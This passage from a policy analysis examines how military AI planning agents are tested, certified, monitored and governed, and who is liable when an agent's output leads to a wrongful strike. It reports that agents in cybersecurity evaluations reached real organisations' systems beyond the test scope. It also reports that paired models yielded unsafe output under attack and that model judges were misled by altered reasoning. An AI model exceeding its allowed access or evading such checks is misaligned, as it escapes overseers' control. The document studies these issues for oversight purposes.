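**Stability.** A planning agent that develops campaign options over many sessions can give two staffs different plans from identical inputs, even when neither staff makes a mistake. Testers can judge each plan on its merits, but to assess the agent they also need to know how widely its plans vary.

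Repeated runs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the 300 results in the assurance case came from 30 reports run ten times each. If all ten runs of each report had the same outcome, testers would have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 9.5%. If the correlation between runs of the same report were 0.5, the 300 runs would be equivalent to about 300/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 55, independent runs, and the limit would be roughly 5.3%.

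Because the agent has memory, it may behave differently after a month on the coast than it did in the test, even though its version number is the same. Freezing its memory would keep the test evidence applicable, but the agent could no longer carry what it had learned from one watch to the next.

**Composition.** The planning agent in the same scenario delegates to supply, strike and collection subagents like those in the strait. Each subagent can pass its own test even if its plan conflicts with another's, so testers find the conflict only when the planning agent combines the plans.

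Models that are safe individually may also be unsafe in combination. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination, so the figure doesn't apply to an ordinary headquarters system, but the experiment shows why testing each model separately is not enough. When whole teams are tested, the effect under study may be smaller than the variation between runs, as it was for seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents.

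**Supervision.** In the force-allocation scenario, an agent continually proposes new tasks for units, and officers approve or reject them. A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether the officers are still checking the proposals. Richard and colleagues identify this weakness but do not assess how to fix it. Assessing a fix would require experiments with people and a measured baseline for the agent's behaviour, because nobody can tell whether officers trust an agent too much without knowing how reliable it is.

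The study relies on public documents and a dozen interviews with experts found through personal contacts, so classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps it describes. The researchers ran no experiments and mostly inferred the weaknesses by comparing what agents do with what test methods require. This is enough to show that a test result can go out of date when an agent's memory changes, but not how quickly or how much it matters in a real headquarters.

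### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how an agent system will behave. They propose ten narrower ones for the first three groups of assumptions:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders rely on the agent only in a stated role and context | Scenarios sampled from a declared set of conditions | War is hard to describe in advance |
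| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | Scores for each recorded step | Labelling the steps is slow and costly |
| Software checks high-consequence actions before they happen | Rules that engineers verify beforehand | Broad mission goals don't translate into precise rules |
| Testers can tell a change in behaviour from noise | Repeated runs from the same starting point | Averages hide instability in single cases |
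| Testers can find the cause of a change | Replays of recorded runs, with the memory altered | A replay includes only what the software recorded |
| Corrections spread through the system in time | Records of what each conclusion depends on | Harm may come before every copy changes |
| Testers can measure how a team departs from its parts' results | Tests of the whole team in different arrangements | Every added agent multiplies the combinations |
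| Testers can examine messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | The messages have no fixed specification |
| Testers can trace a failure and follow its spread | Deliberately inserted faults | A well-formed but false statement may pass |
| Testers can detect unplanned group behaviour | Monitoring of coordination between agents | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

They think testing could again support four kinds of claim once the methods mature: claims about an agent's bounded role, the correctness of its whole sequence of actions, the rules a program enforces on it, and the measured variation between its runs. Many of the methods have been described only in preprints, and nobody has validated them for command and control.

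A claim that the harbour agents "support sound strike planning" would be too broad. A force might instead show that a separate program stops any agent from deleting a mark of doubt, and that the subagent adds this mark to at least 95% of test reports in which an analyst expressed doubt. These claims would cover the error at Warehouse 4, but they would not show whether the agents propose good targets.

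Judging trajectories is laborious, so developers often have another language model do it. In tests on the first set of agent trajectories that experts had labelled for evaluating such judges, none did well on every type of task. Judges may also change their verdicts when someone rewords the marking instructions without changing what the instructions mean. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend model judges for exploring and sorting results but not for certification.

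A test may also fail to contain the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity evaluations had reached the systems of real organisations, which the tests were not meant to involve. Richard and colleagues treat the disclosures as a sign that developers still struggle to evaluate their own models. The incidents don't show how often planning or logistics agents would fail, but they are a reason to enforce an agent's limits with controls outside the model, during tests as well as in service.

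### Approval that expires

An agent's behaviour can change in service, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a decision that an authority must keep renewing. Each piece of evidence would expire under specified conditions, such as a new model, an additional subagent or a measured change in behaviour. A named person or office would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

One way to detect a change in a fielded agent is to keep an unchanged copy of the certified version and give it a sample of the inputs that the fielded agent receives. Suppose both read the same 200 reports each week, and two unchanged copies would disagree on 4% of them by chance. Disagreement on 3% in the first week would be no sign of change, but chance would be an unlikely explanation for 11% in the fourth week, because the standard error at 4% is only about 1.4 percentage points.

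But the comparison doesn't show which agent is right. The fielded agent may have learned which lorries belong to the food cooperative, or it may have begun to omit doubts. Someone has to read the 22 reports on which they disagree. A fixed reference is useful because monitoring software that continually updates its baseline for normal behaviour may miss a slow change.

Other industries already use conditional approval. Aviation and nuclear power offer models for renewing accreditation, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers agree with it in advance on a limited range of changes. An armed force could approve new map data this way but require fresh tests for a new language model. Nobody has established how large a change in an agent's behaviour should trigger a new test or a withdrawal from service.

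### The Pentagon's requirements

The Pentagon's test office published a manual on AI-enabled systems in 2024. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), the manual requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, so that a model can't pass because it was trained on the test data. The department also defines an assurance case in much the same way as above. But each armed service decides what counts as sufficient evidence, including how many samples testers need and which attacks they must simulate. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine faults, the Navy doesn't have to read the results before adapting the model for ships' turbines.

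In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to form a team by June 2026 to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 also called for standard testing methods. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an August commentary in War on the Rocks, the memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to provide it and directed no funding to it.

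The requirements also conflict with the Pentagon's timetable. Courtney reports that security authorisation for software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer, while the January strategy calls for new models within thirty days of release. Courtney points out that the board Hegseth created to waive requirements deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise, and instead proposes a permanent certification process with different tiers of assurance.

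### The Pentagon's capacity to test

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to provide independent oversight of the services' trials of weapon systems. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to drop redundant functions and those not required by law, and to keep only 30 civilian posts. His reason, given in the Department of Defense memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), was that some of its work did not support operational agility or efficient use of resources. Former officials told Defense One, in *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), that the cut might lower the quality of the office's second opinions but might not affect safety.

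The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. Its report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff had taken on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they didn't know. They told the auditors that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Staff also had trouble accessing test data for about two months, after work stopped on a support contract.

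Sources give different figures for the size of the office before the cut. The posts in GAO's appendix add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites another part of the same GAO report for a figure of 126 before the cut. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. On the appendix figures, each post covered about three programmes before the cut, almost six just after it and nearly four by January 2026.

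The office has withdrawn its annual reports from public view, including those from past years that had already been published. An official justified this by saying that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That danger is plausible, but, as Congress pointed out in its letter, the law requires an unclassified version. By May 2026 the office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

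The Pentagon also has few specialists in responsible AI. Their division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also leads Agent Network, so the same office must deliver the agents quickly and provide much of the guidance on using them safely. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), drawing on a second GAO report, from October 2026, reported that the division had filled three of its ten posts by February. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

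For the same report, auditors surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February. Still, when the test evidence for an agent can go out of date in service, its original approval depends on monitoring.

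The War on the Rocks commentary concludes that no part of the Pentagon can independently test generative AI at the scale the Pentagon needs, and that it relies on suppliers' benchmarks instead. The commentary also says the Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, although it had announced the launch of one of them, Agent Network, in June.

### Fielding early and learning in use

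Supporters of early fielding argue that waiting also has drawbacks, because an opponent may adopt a useful tool first and developers may replace the model before a long test ends. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, says that bringing innovation offices together under the department's chief technology officer has let his office move much faster. Operators may also find faults that testers didn't think of, and Richard and colleagues agree that some evidence can come only from use in service.

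Learning about a system while it is in use still requires testers. In December 2025, GAO recommended that Pentagon policies involve testers when programmes are first planned, and call for repeated rounds of testing and for collecting users' views throughout. The department agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one. According to the letter from Congress, the department had acted on none of them by August 2026. War on the Rocks welcomes the removal of old barriers but says that skipping tests could slow adoption, because commanders will avoid tools they don't trust.

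A human staff could also run an agent alongside their own work for a time, without giving it any authority to act, and compare its output with theirs. At 15 doubtful reports a day, collecting 300 results from the subagent in the assurance case would take 20 days, leaving 10 days of the Pentagon's 30-day window for testing everything else. Testers could run 300 archived reports much faster, but the enemy might have changed tactics since those reports were written. If the next model arrived three months later, testers would have to collect new evidence for it.

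## The rules on delegating military decisions to AI

Tests can show how often an agent leaves out a recorded doubt, but governments decide by rule which jobs it may do. They wrote most of the existing rules with weapons in mind. Those rules plainly cover a drone that picks its own target and attacks it, but they may not cover the agents that put Warehouse 4 on a strike list.

### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers target nomination

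Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary doesn't define "appropriate". The directive covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that isn't a weapon system. A surveillance drone over the harbour falls outside it, as does any agent that isn't part of a weapon system.

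The battery's agent may cue targets to an officer, as a semi-autonomous weapon system can, but whether it is part of one depends on how the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms defines a weapon system. The dictionary has long defined it as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, materials, services, personnel and means of delivery required for self-sufficiency. The phrase "required for self-sufficiency" narrows the broad term "related equipment". The island battery could fire its rockets before the operational headquarters had an agent, so that agent is probably not part of the weapon system. If engineers built the same software into the launcher's fire control, and the crew could no longer aim without it, the software would probably be part of the weapon system.

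| Arrangement | Status under the directive | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A headquarters agent nominates Warehouse 4 and an officer selects it | Probably outside | No duties under the directive for the agent |
| The launcher's own fire control nominates it and an officer selects it | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Testing, legal review and rules on the operator's display |
| The software selects it and the launcher fires unless an officer cancels | Autonomous weapon system | All of these, plus approval by three senior officials |

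The duties in the second row would be useful for a headquarters agent. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", relevant personnel must be able to audit the system's data sources, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. But under the most likely reading, these duties don't apply to an agent that supplies the same rocket with its target from a headquarters fifty kilometres away.

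The three officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive and non-lethal systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms requires a new review. Replacing the language model inside such a weapon might well count as a substantial change, and the new review would make it hard to meet the Pentagon's thirty-day target for adopting new models.

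The directive is also aimed at a different kind of accident. It is meant to prevent unintended engagements, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. A missile that veers from a warship to a ferry is a clear case. At Warehouse 4, the rocket would hit the building the officer chose, but the officer's reasons for choosing it would be wrong. Civilian deaths there might still count as unacceptable collateral damage, even though the weapon had worked correctly.

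The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, apply to its AI capabilities in general, including the headquarters agent. They require personnel to understand how a system works and to be able to deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways, but they don't include an approval procedure like the one for autonomous weapons.

The directive has no force outside the Pentagon. The Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* pointed out in 2023 that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA and that the United States had no government-wide policy on such weapons. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that year that the revised directive imposed no major new limits and mainly helped developers navigate the review.

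### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The joint targeting doctrine covers more of what agents do, because it sets out how US forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported its contents on 25 June, the day the Pentagon launched Agent Network.

A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from current "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates each action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The latter is close to what this field calls a human on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

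These passages describe a possible future and do not authorise anyone to field such a system. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for priorities, timing and compliance with the law of war. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions shaped by AI, but does not supply them. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The missing guidelines would have to specify, for example, whether adding a warehouse to a target list counts as such a decision.

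One hope in the doctrine is that AI software will corroborate a report by comparing data from several platforms. That works when the platforms observed the target independently. In the harbour, however, three headquarters would appear to agree because they had all relied on the same drone flight.

The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision also gives more attention to reducing civilian harm. The revision appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could prevent some errors of this kind, for example by automatically checking a target against public maps and flagging mismatches for a person to review. This check would be valuable, but a conventional program could also do it, and it wouldn't have found an unregistered food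 store.

The public can't read the revised doctrine. The latest version available is from 2018, so outsiders depend on the passages that Bloomberg quoted.

### The June memorandum and the missing directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It covers all AI in the national security agencies, including planning and nominating agents as well as weapons. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A system could meet that definition if an officer could monitor and cancel its actions, even without approving them in advance. The published text does not use the phrase "human judgment", which is central to Directive 3000.09.

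The memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The update must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and the Pentagon must then review it every year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the update might radically change the American approach to warfare with AI. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, argues that the memorandum gives only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law.

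No updated directive was public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the document without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum doesn't require publication. But a law from December 2023 requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about changes to the directive within thirty days, so members of Congress may learn of an update before the public does. A provision in the defence authorisation act for 2025 also requires regular reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision mentions software that only makes recommendations.

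One sentence in the update could close the gap over nomination by extending the directive's testing and auditing duties to any software whose output is the basis for selecting a target. The update could instead widen the gap by replacing "appropriate levels of human judgment" with the memorandum's idea of controllability.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Hegseth proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets out the next steps. By the end of December, the Pentagon is to consult Congress about the command's authority to buy equipment and act in some respects like a separate service. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is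 to start work by October 2027.

A new unified command needs legislation, but the memo says that if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate powers he already has. The approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces at low cost. The reported text sets no limits on their autonomy.

The command would matter to battle management because someone has to direct the drones. Davidovic notes that in January the Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for orchestrators that could assign tasks to autonomous vehicles from plain-language orders. The unit's director, Owen West, is now on leave to set up the command. An agent that assigns targets to armed drones is much closer to part of a weapon system than one that drafts convoy schedules. If the drones attack whatever it assigns, with no operator selecting the targets, the agent and drones together would need senior review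 under the present directive.

### Anthropic and the limits of a contract

Suppliers can also try to set limits in their contracts. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, according to AP. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. President Trump then tried to bar federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth also tried to have Anthropic classed as a supply chain risk, a status intended to guard against foreign sabotage of national security systems, and Anthropic sued.

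The company's argument was partly technical. Bloomberg reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, held that the models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. A developer may well know more than its customer about how its model fails. The government did not want a private company to decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. A commander who depends on a model has reason to worry that the supplier could object halfway through a campaign.

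Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, they would not have restricted most battle management, because the proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons, like the directive, applied to the end of the kill chain. Claude reportedly suggested and ranked targets inside Maven during the war with Iran, which the ban would have allowed as long as people made the final decision.

The June memorandum affects every supplier, not only the company in the lawsuit. It orders agencies to make sure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Exceptions last at most a year.

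These rules may allow a contract clause that merely forbids a use, since it gives the supplier no way to stop the software, but they clearly rule out a remote switch. It is less clear whether they allow a model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests. The developer would see this training as a safety feature, but an officer whose strike plan the model rejects would see a company preventing the use of a system. The memorandum doesn't settle which view is right, though the January strategy's demand for "any lawful use" suggests that the officer's is.

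Contract limits are a weak safeguard because a government can change suppliers. At the end of June, Bloomberg still described Anthropic as a provider to the Pentagon's classified networks, but Indo-Pacific Command was already preparing to replace one model with another.

### The UN text on human judgement and control

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of governmental experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

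*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use of lethal autonomous weapons would comply with the law of armed conflict. It prohibited attacks on civilians with these weapons and barred states from making or acquiring any that could not be used lawfully. The term "context-appropriate" allowed the human role to vary. For example, a person might approve each strike in a city but set only the area and duration for a weapon that hunts submarines.

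According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair later moved the clause from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The change matters because a specific obligation, unlike a restatement of existing law, might require a state to do something new.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement. The phrase may have changed in the final week. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from a preparatory meeting in September, the chair refers to "control and human judgment" without the word "context-appropriate". Austria complained at that meeting that a few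 delegations had made late changes and that important paragraphs were missing.

States also disagree about what the agreed words require. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon. If other states read the text that way, it restates duties that armed forces already had.

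The draft applies to weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so it doesn't cover an agent that only nominates targets, whatever the final wording. It doesn't cover the strike on Warehouse 4 either, because an officer approves it. Davidovic argues that agents that fuse data for lethal operations can't meet the UN standard. Her argument may show that the reasons for the standard apply to these agents, but the obligation itself doesn't apply to them.

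### The November Review Conference

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a binding instrument, and about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russia's procedural objections also led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

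The compromise, reached on 21 November, gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the path to a binding instrument is "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate at once.

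Britain, China and Russia had all welcomed the experts' report in September, for different reasons. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the report, kept the consensus and drew on military and technical expertise. It did not say whether the result should be binding. China supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to all. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control an important part of complying with the law, but said each state should choose its own forms of control.

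### Rules that reach decision support

A second international process, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began with a summit in The Hague in 2023. It has a wider scope, covering military AI in general, including intelligence analysis and planning. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about sixty countries endorsed a non-binding plan of action, but China did not. Davidovic describes a strategy document from REAIM's expert commission that starts from the whole life of an AI system, from design to use. The commission considers the erosion of human judgement in decisions about force a key concern, and wants people to keep making the moral judgements and answering for them.

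That description fits the harbour much better than the UN text does, but it calls for human moral agency only in general terms. A headquarters could sincerely endorse the document and still let an agent delete "civilian use unconfirmed", because the principle doesn't specify which deletions a programmer should block.

States have made their most specific promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. The 2022 statement covers more, because an agent that summarizes early-warning reports informs a decision even if it never makes one. However, "involvement" could mean anything from writing the report to glancing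 at it. Russia joined neither statement.

American policy on AI in nuclear decisions has become less clear. Guidance that accompanied a Biden memorandum of October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. The June 2026 memorandum rescinds the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes that ban. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex may. Congress declared in the authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

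| Text | Force | Does it reach an agent that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Pentagon | Probably not, unless the agent is part of a weapon system |
| US joint targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Guides US forces | Yes |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Binds US agencies | Yes |
| UN experts' text, September 2026 | Not binding | No |
| REAIM documents | Not binding | Yes |
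| US, British and French nuclear statement, 2022 | Political promise | Yes, if it informs a nuclear decision |
| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | Political promise | Not expressly |
| Law of armed conflict | Binding | Yes, through the people who plan and approve attacks |

### Binding limits, existing law and speed

Supporters of a treaty argue that general principles are too loose for weapons whose users may not know the targets in advance. Austria warned in September that without common rules, many different national interpretations could undermine international law. The UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals could acquire weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Campaigners think the existing draft is a good enough starting point for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional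 Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls its mix of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on that basis.

Support is broader in the UN General Assembly. In resolution 80/57 it asked the convention's members to finish the text with a view to future negotiations, and in October 2026, 163 states backed a call in one of its committees to negotiate an instrument. But voting for a resolution commits a state to little, and the states that build the most advanced systems are among those that resist.

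A working paper from the ICRC (2026) proposes a binding rule that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missile launchers. A warehouse becomes a military objective only because of what somebody stores in it, so an autonomous weapon could never attack Warehouse 4 under this rule, however high a probability its software assigned to mines being there. But the rule would not stop an agent from nominating the warehouse to an officer as a target.

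Russia and the United States hold that existing law is enough. It already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. Russia adds that autonomous systems could reduce harm to civilians, so early restrictions might prevent an improvement. The argument for relying on existing law is stronger for decision support than for weapons, because the duty to take precautions binds whoever plans or approves an attack, no matter who or what compiled the target list. That duty therefore covers the warehouse example, which the UN text does not cover.

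Existing law is weak here because it doesn't specify how much checking is feasible. An officer with 96 seconds for each recommendation might claim that calling the analyst wasn't feasible. A critic could reply that the headquarters caused the time shortage by letting its agents produce 300 recommendations a shift. Countries could settle this without a treaty by adopting national rules that require a minimum check for each kind of target.

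The remaining objection is that requiring approvals would lose battles. Suppose twelve missiles approach a ship together at 300 metres a second and appear on its radar 24 kilometres away, which gives the crew 80 seconds. Even if interceptors reached their targets instantly, an officer who needs ten seconds to approve each interception could approve only eight, and four missiles would get through. Training would not close that gap, so a rule requiring approval for every shot would leave ships unable to stop such attacks.

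Few of the proposals would require it. Directive 3000.09 already exempts supervised systems from senior review when they defend crewed ships and bases against such attacks. The ICRC's limits would also allow these systems, because an incoming missile is a military objective by nature. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI deciding what to hit, but only once people are confident that it will use violence only where they intend.

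The argument from speed is harder to judge for attacks on land. If soldiers spend three minutes checking a launcher in an orchard, it might escape and fire on a convoy, and an enemy that skipped the check would have an advantage. A warehouse on a quay will still be there in an hour, so there is time to check it. If a rule required the same approval for both, armed forces would either lose launchers or strike buildings that nobody had examined. It therefore matters a great deal whether governments write rules for kinds of targets or for kinds of machines, and so far they have mostly written them for kinds of machines.

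## Who answers when an agent contributes to a wrong decision

Most rules on military AI concern what people must do before a strike, but after a wrong one, somebody has to establish who was at fault and what the state owes the victims. Suppose the watch officer approves the attack on Warehouse 4 at 14:20. Two rockets kill eleven members of the food cooperative and bring down the crane on the quay, and the long crates turn out to hold shelving.

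| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre commander | That linked agents would turn the order into tasks | The goal, and whether to use the agents | Clear limits and a system fit for the job |
| Staff who configured the agents | That the site list had no field for doubt | Formats, permissions and checks | A way for doubts to reach whoever approves a strike |
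| Watch officer | The label "mine store" | The approval | Feasible steps to verify the target |
| Testers | How often the subagent lost a doubt in their tests | The evidence behind the decision to field it | A plain account of what they had not tested |
| Supplier | How its model tends to shorten text | The model and its updates | What the contract promised, and warnings of known faults |
| State | Whatever its various offices knew | Its forces and their equipment | Obedience to the law of armed conflict, and reparation for breaches |

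No court can try an agent, but it was an agent that deleted the analyst's doubt about civilian use, so nobody who could have stopped the strike knew about it.

### Criminal liability

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object. Under Article 30, a prosecutor must normally prove that the accused meant to cause the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, concludes that not even gross negligence meets this standard. The watch officer believed the warehouse held mines, so a prosecution would fail.

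Some courts have accepted less than intent. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops had besieged Sarajevo, and held that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Recklessness means recognising a serious risk and going ahead anyway, whereas negligence means failing to recognise a risk that a careful officer would have seen.

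Under either standard, the case depends on what the officer was aware of, and the agents largely determined that. If the screen had shown "civilian use unconfirmed", approving the strike without calling the analyst might have been reckless. Because it showed "mine store", the officer was negligent at most. An agent's wording could therefore determine whether anyone had committed a crime, even though the evidence about the building was the same either way.

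The presumption of civilian status has a similar weakness. If attackers doubt whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a school, for military action, they must presume that it is not. This rule protects people only if the person deciding has a doubt. A warehouse may not count as a normally civilian object, in which case the rule would not apply.

A commander may also know only the agents' error rate. Suppose the commander knows that one in every hundred strikes the agents nominate was nominated because a doubt about the target got lost along the way. The chance of at least one such strike among 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew a wrong strike would occur in the ordinary course of events. But the same reasoning would apply to any army that relies on human analysts with a 1% error rate, and criminal courts don't normally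 treat a small known risk of error as an intention to kill civilians. The prosecutor's case would be stronger if the commander knew that the agents repeatedly missed one kind of site, such as food stores.

### Command responsibility and discipline

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if he or she "should have known" of them, had effective control over the forces, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. The test for civilian superiors, which Just Security describes as the test for commanders, requires that the superior knew of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it.

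The theatre commander arguably should have known that the site list left no room for doubt. But the article also requires that subordinates committed a crime, and the watch officer didn't commit one. The agent can't count as the subordinate either, because in current law it isn't a person who can commit a crime. The War on the Rocks essay that recommends commanding agents as subordinates describes a way to manage them, not their legal status. A commander can switch an agent off but can't punish it or hand it over to a prosecutor. The law therefore treats the agent as equipment, and the legal question is how well the commander used it.

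After a first wrong strike, investigators might trace the deaths to doubts the agents had deleted. If the commander then left the agents running unchanged, a prosecutor could charge a second such strike as the commander's own reckless act, without having to find a guilty subordinate.

Military discipline has a lower threshold. Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty. According to Just Security, a prosecutor must show that a service member had a duty, knew of it or should have known, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor does not have to prove intent to hit civilians. The staff who configured the agents are the most exposed, since they knew the list had no field for doubt. Their best defence would be that no order had made anyone responsible for ensuring that an analyst's doubt was passed on. The article is aimed at service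 members, so it will seldom apply to a supplier's engineers.

Armed forces often discipline people for wrong decisions without putting them on trial. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined sixteen people, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but charged nobody with a crime because it judged the attack unintentional.

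### The state and the supplier

A state answers for the acts of its armed forces. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a claimant must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations. The claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant harm unless the obligation itself requires it. The agents' part in the decision is fairly easy to attribute to the state because its force used them in its own operation, and the state can't escape responsibility by showing that no officer chose to delete the words.

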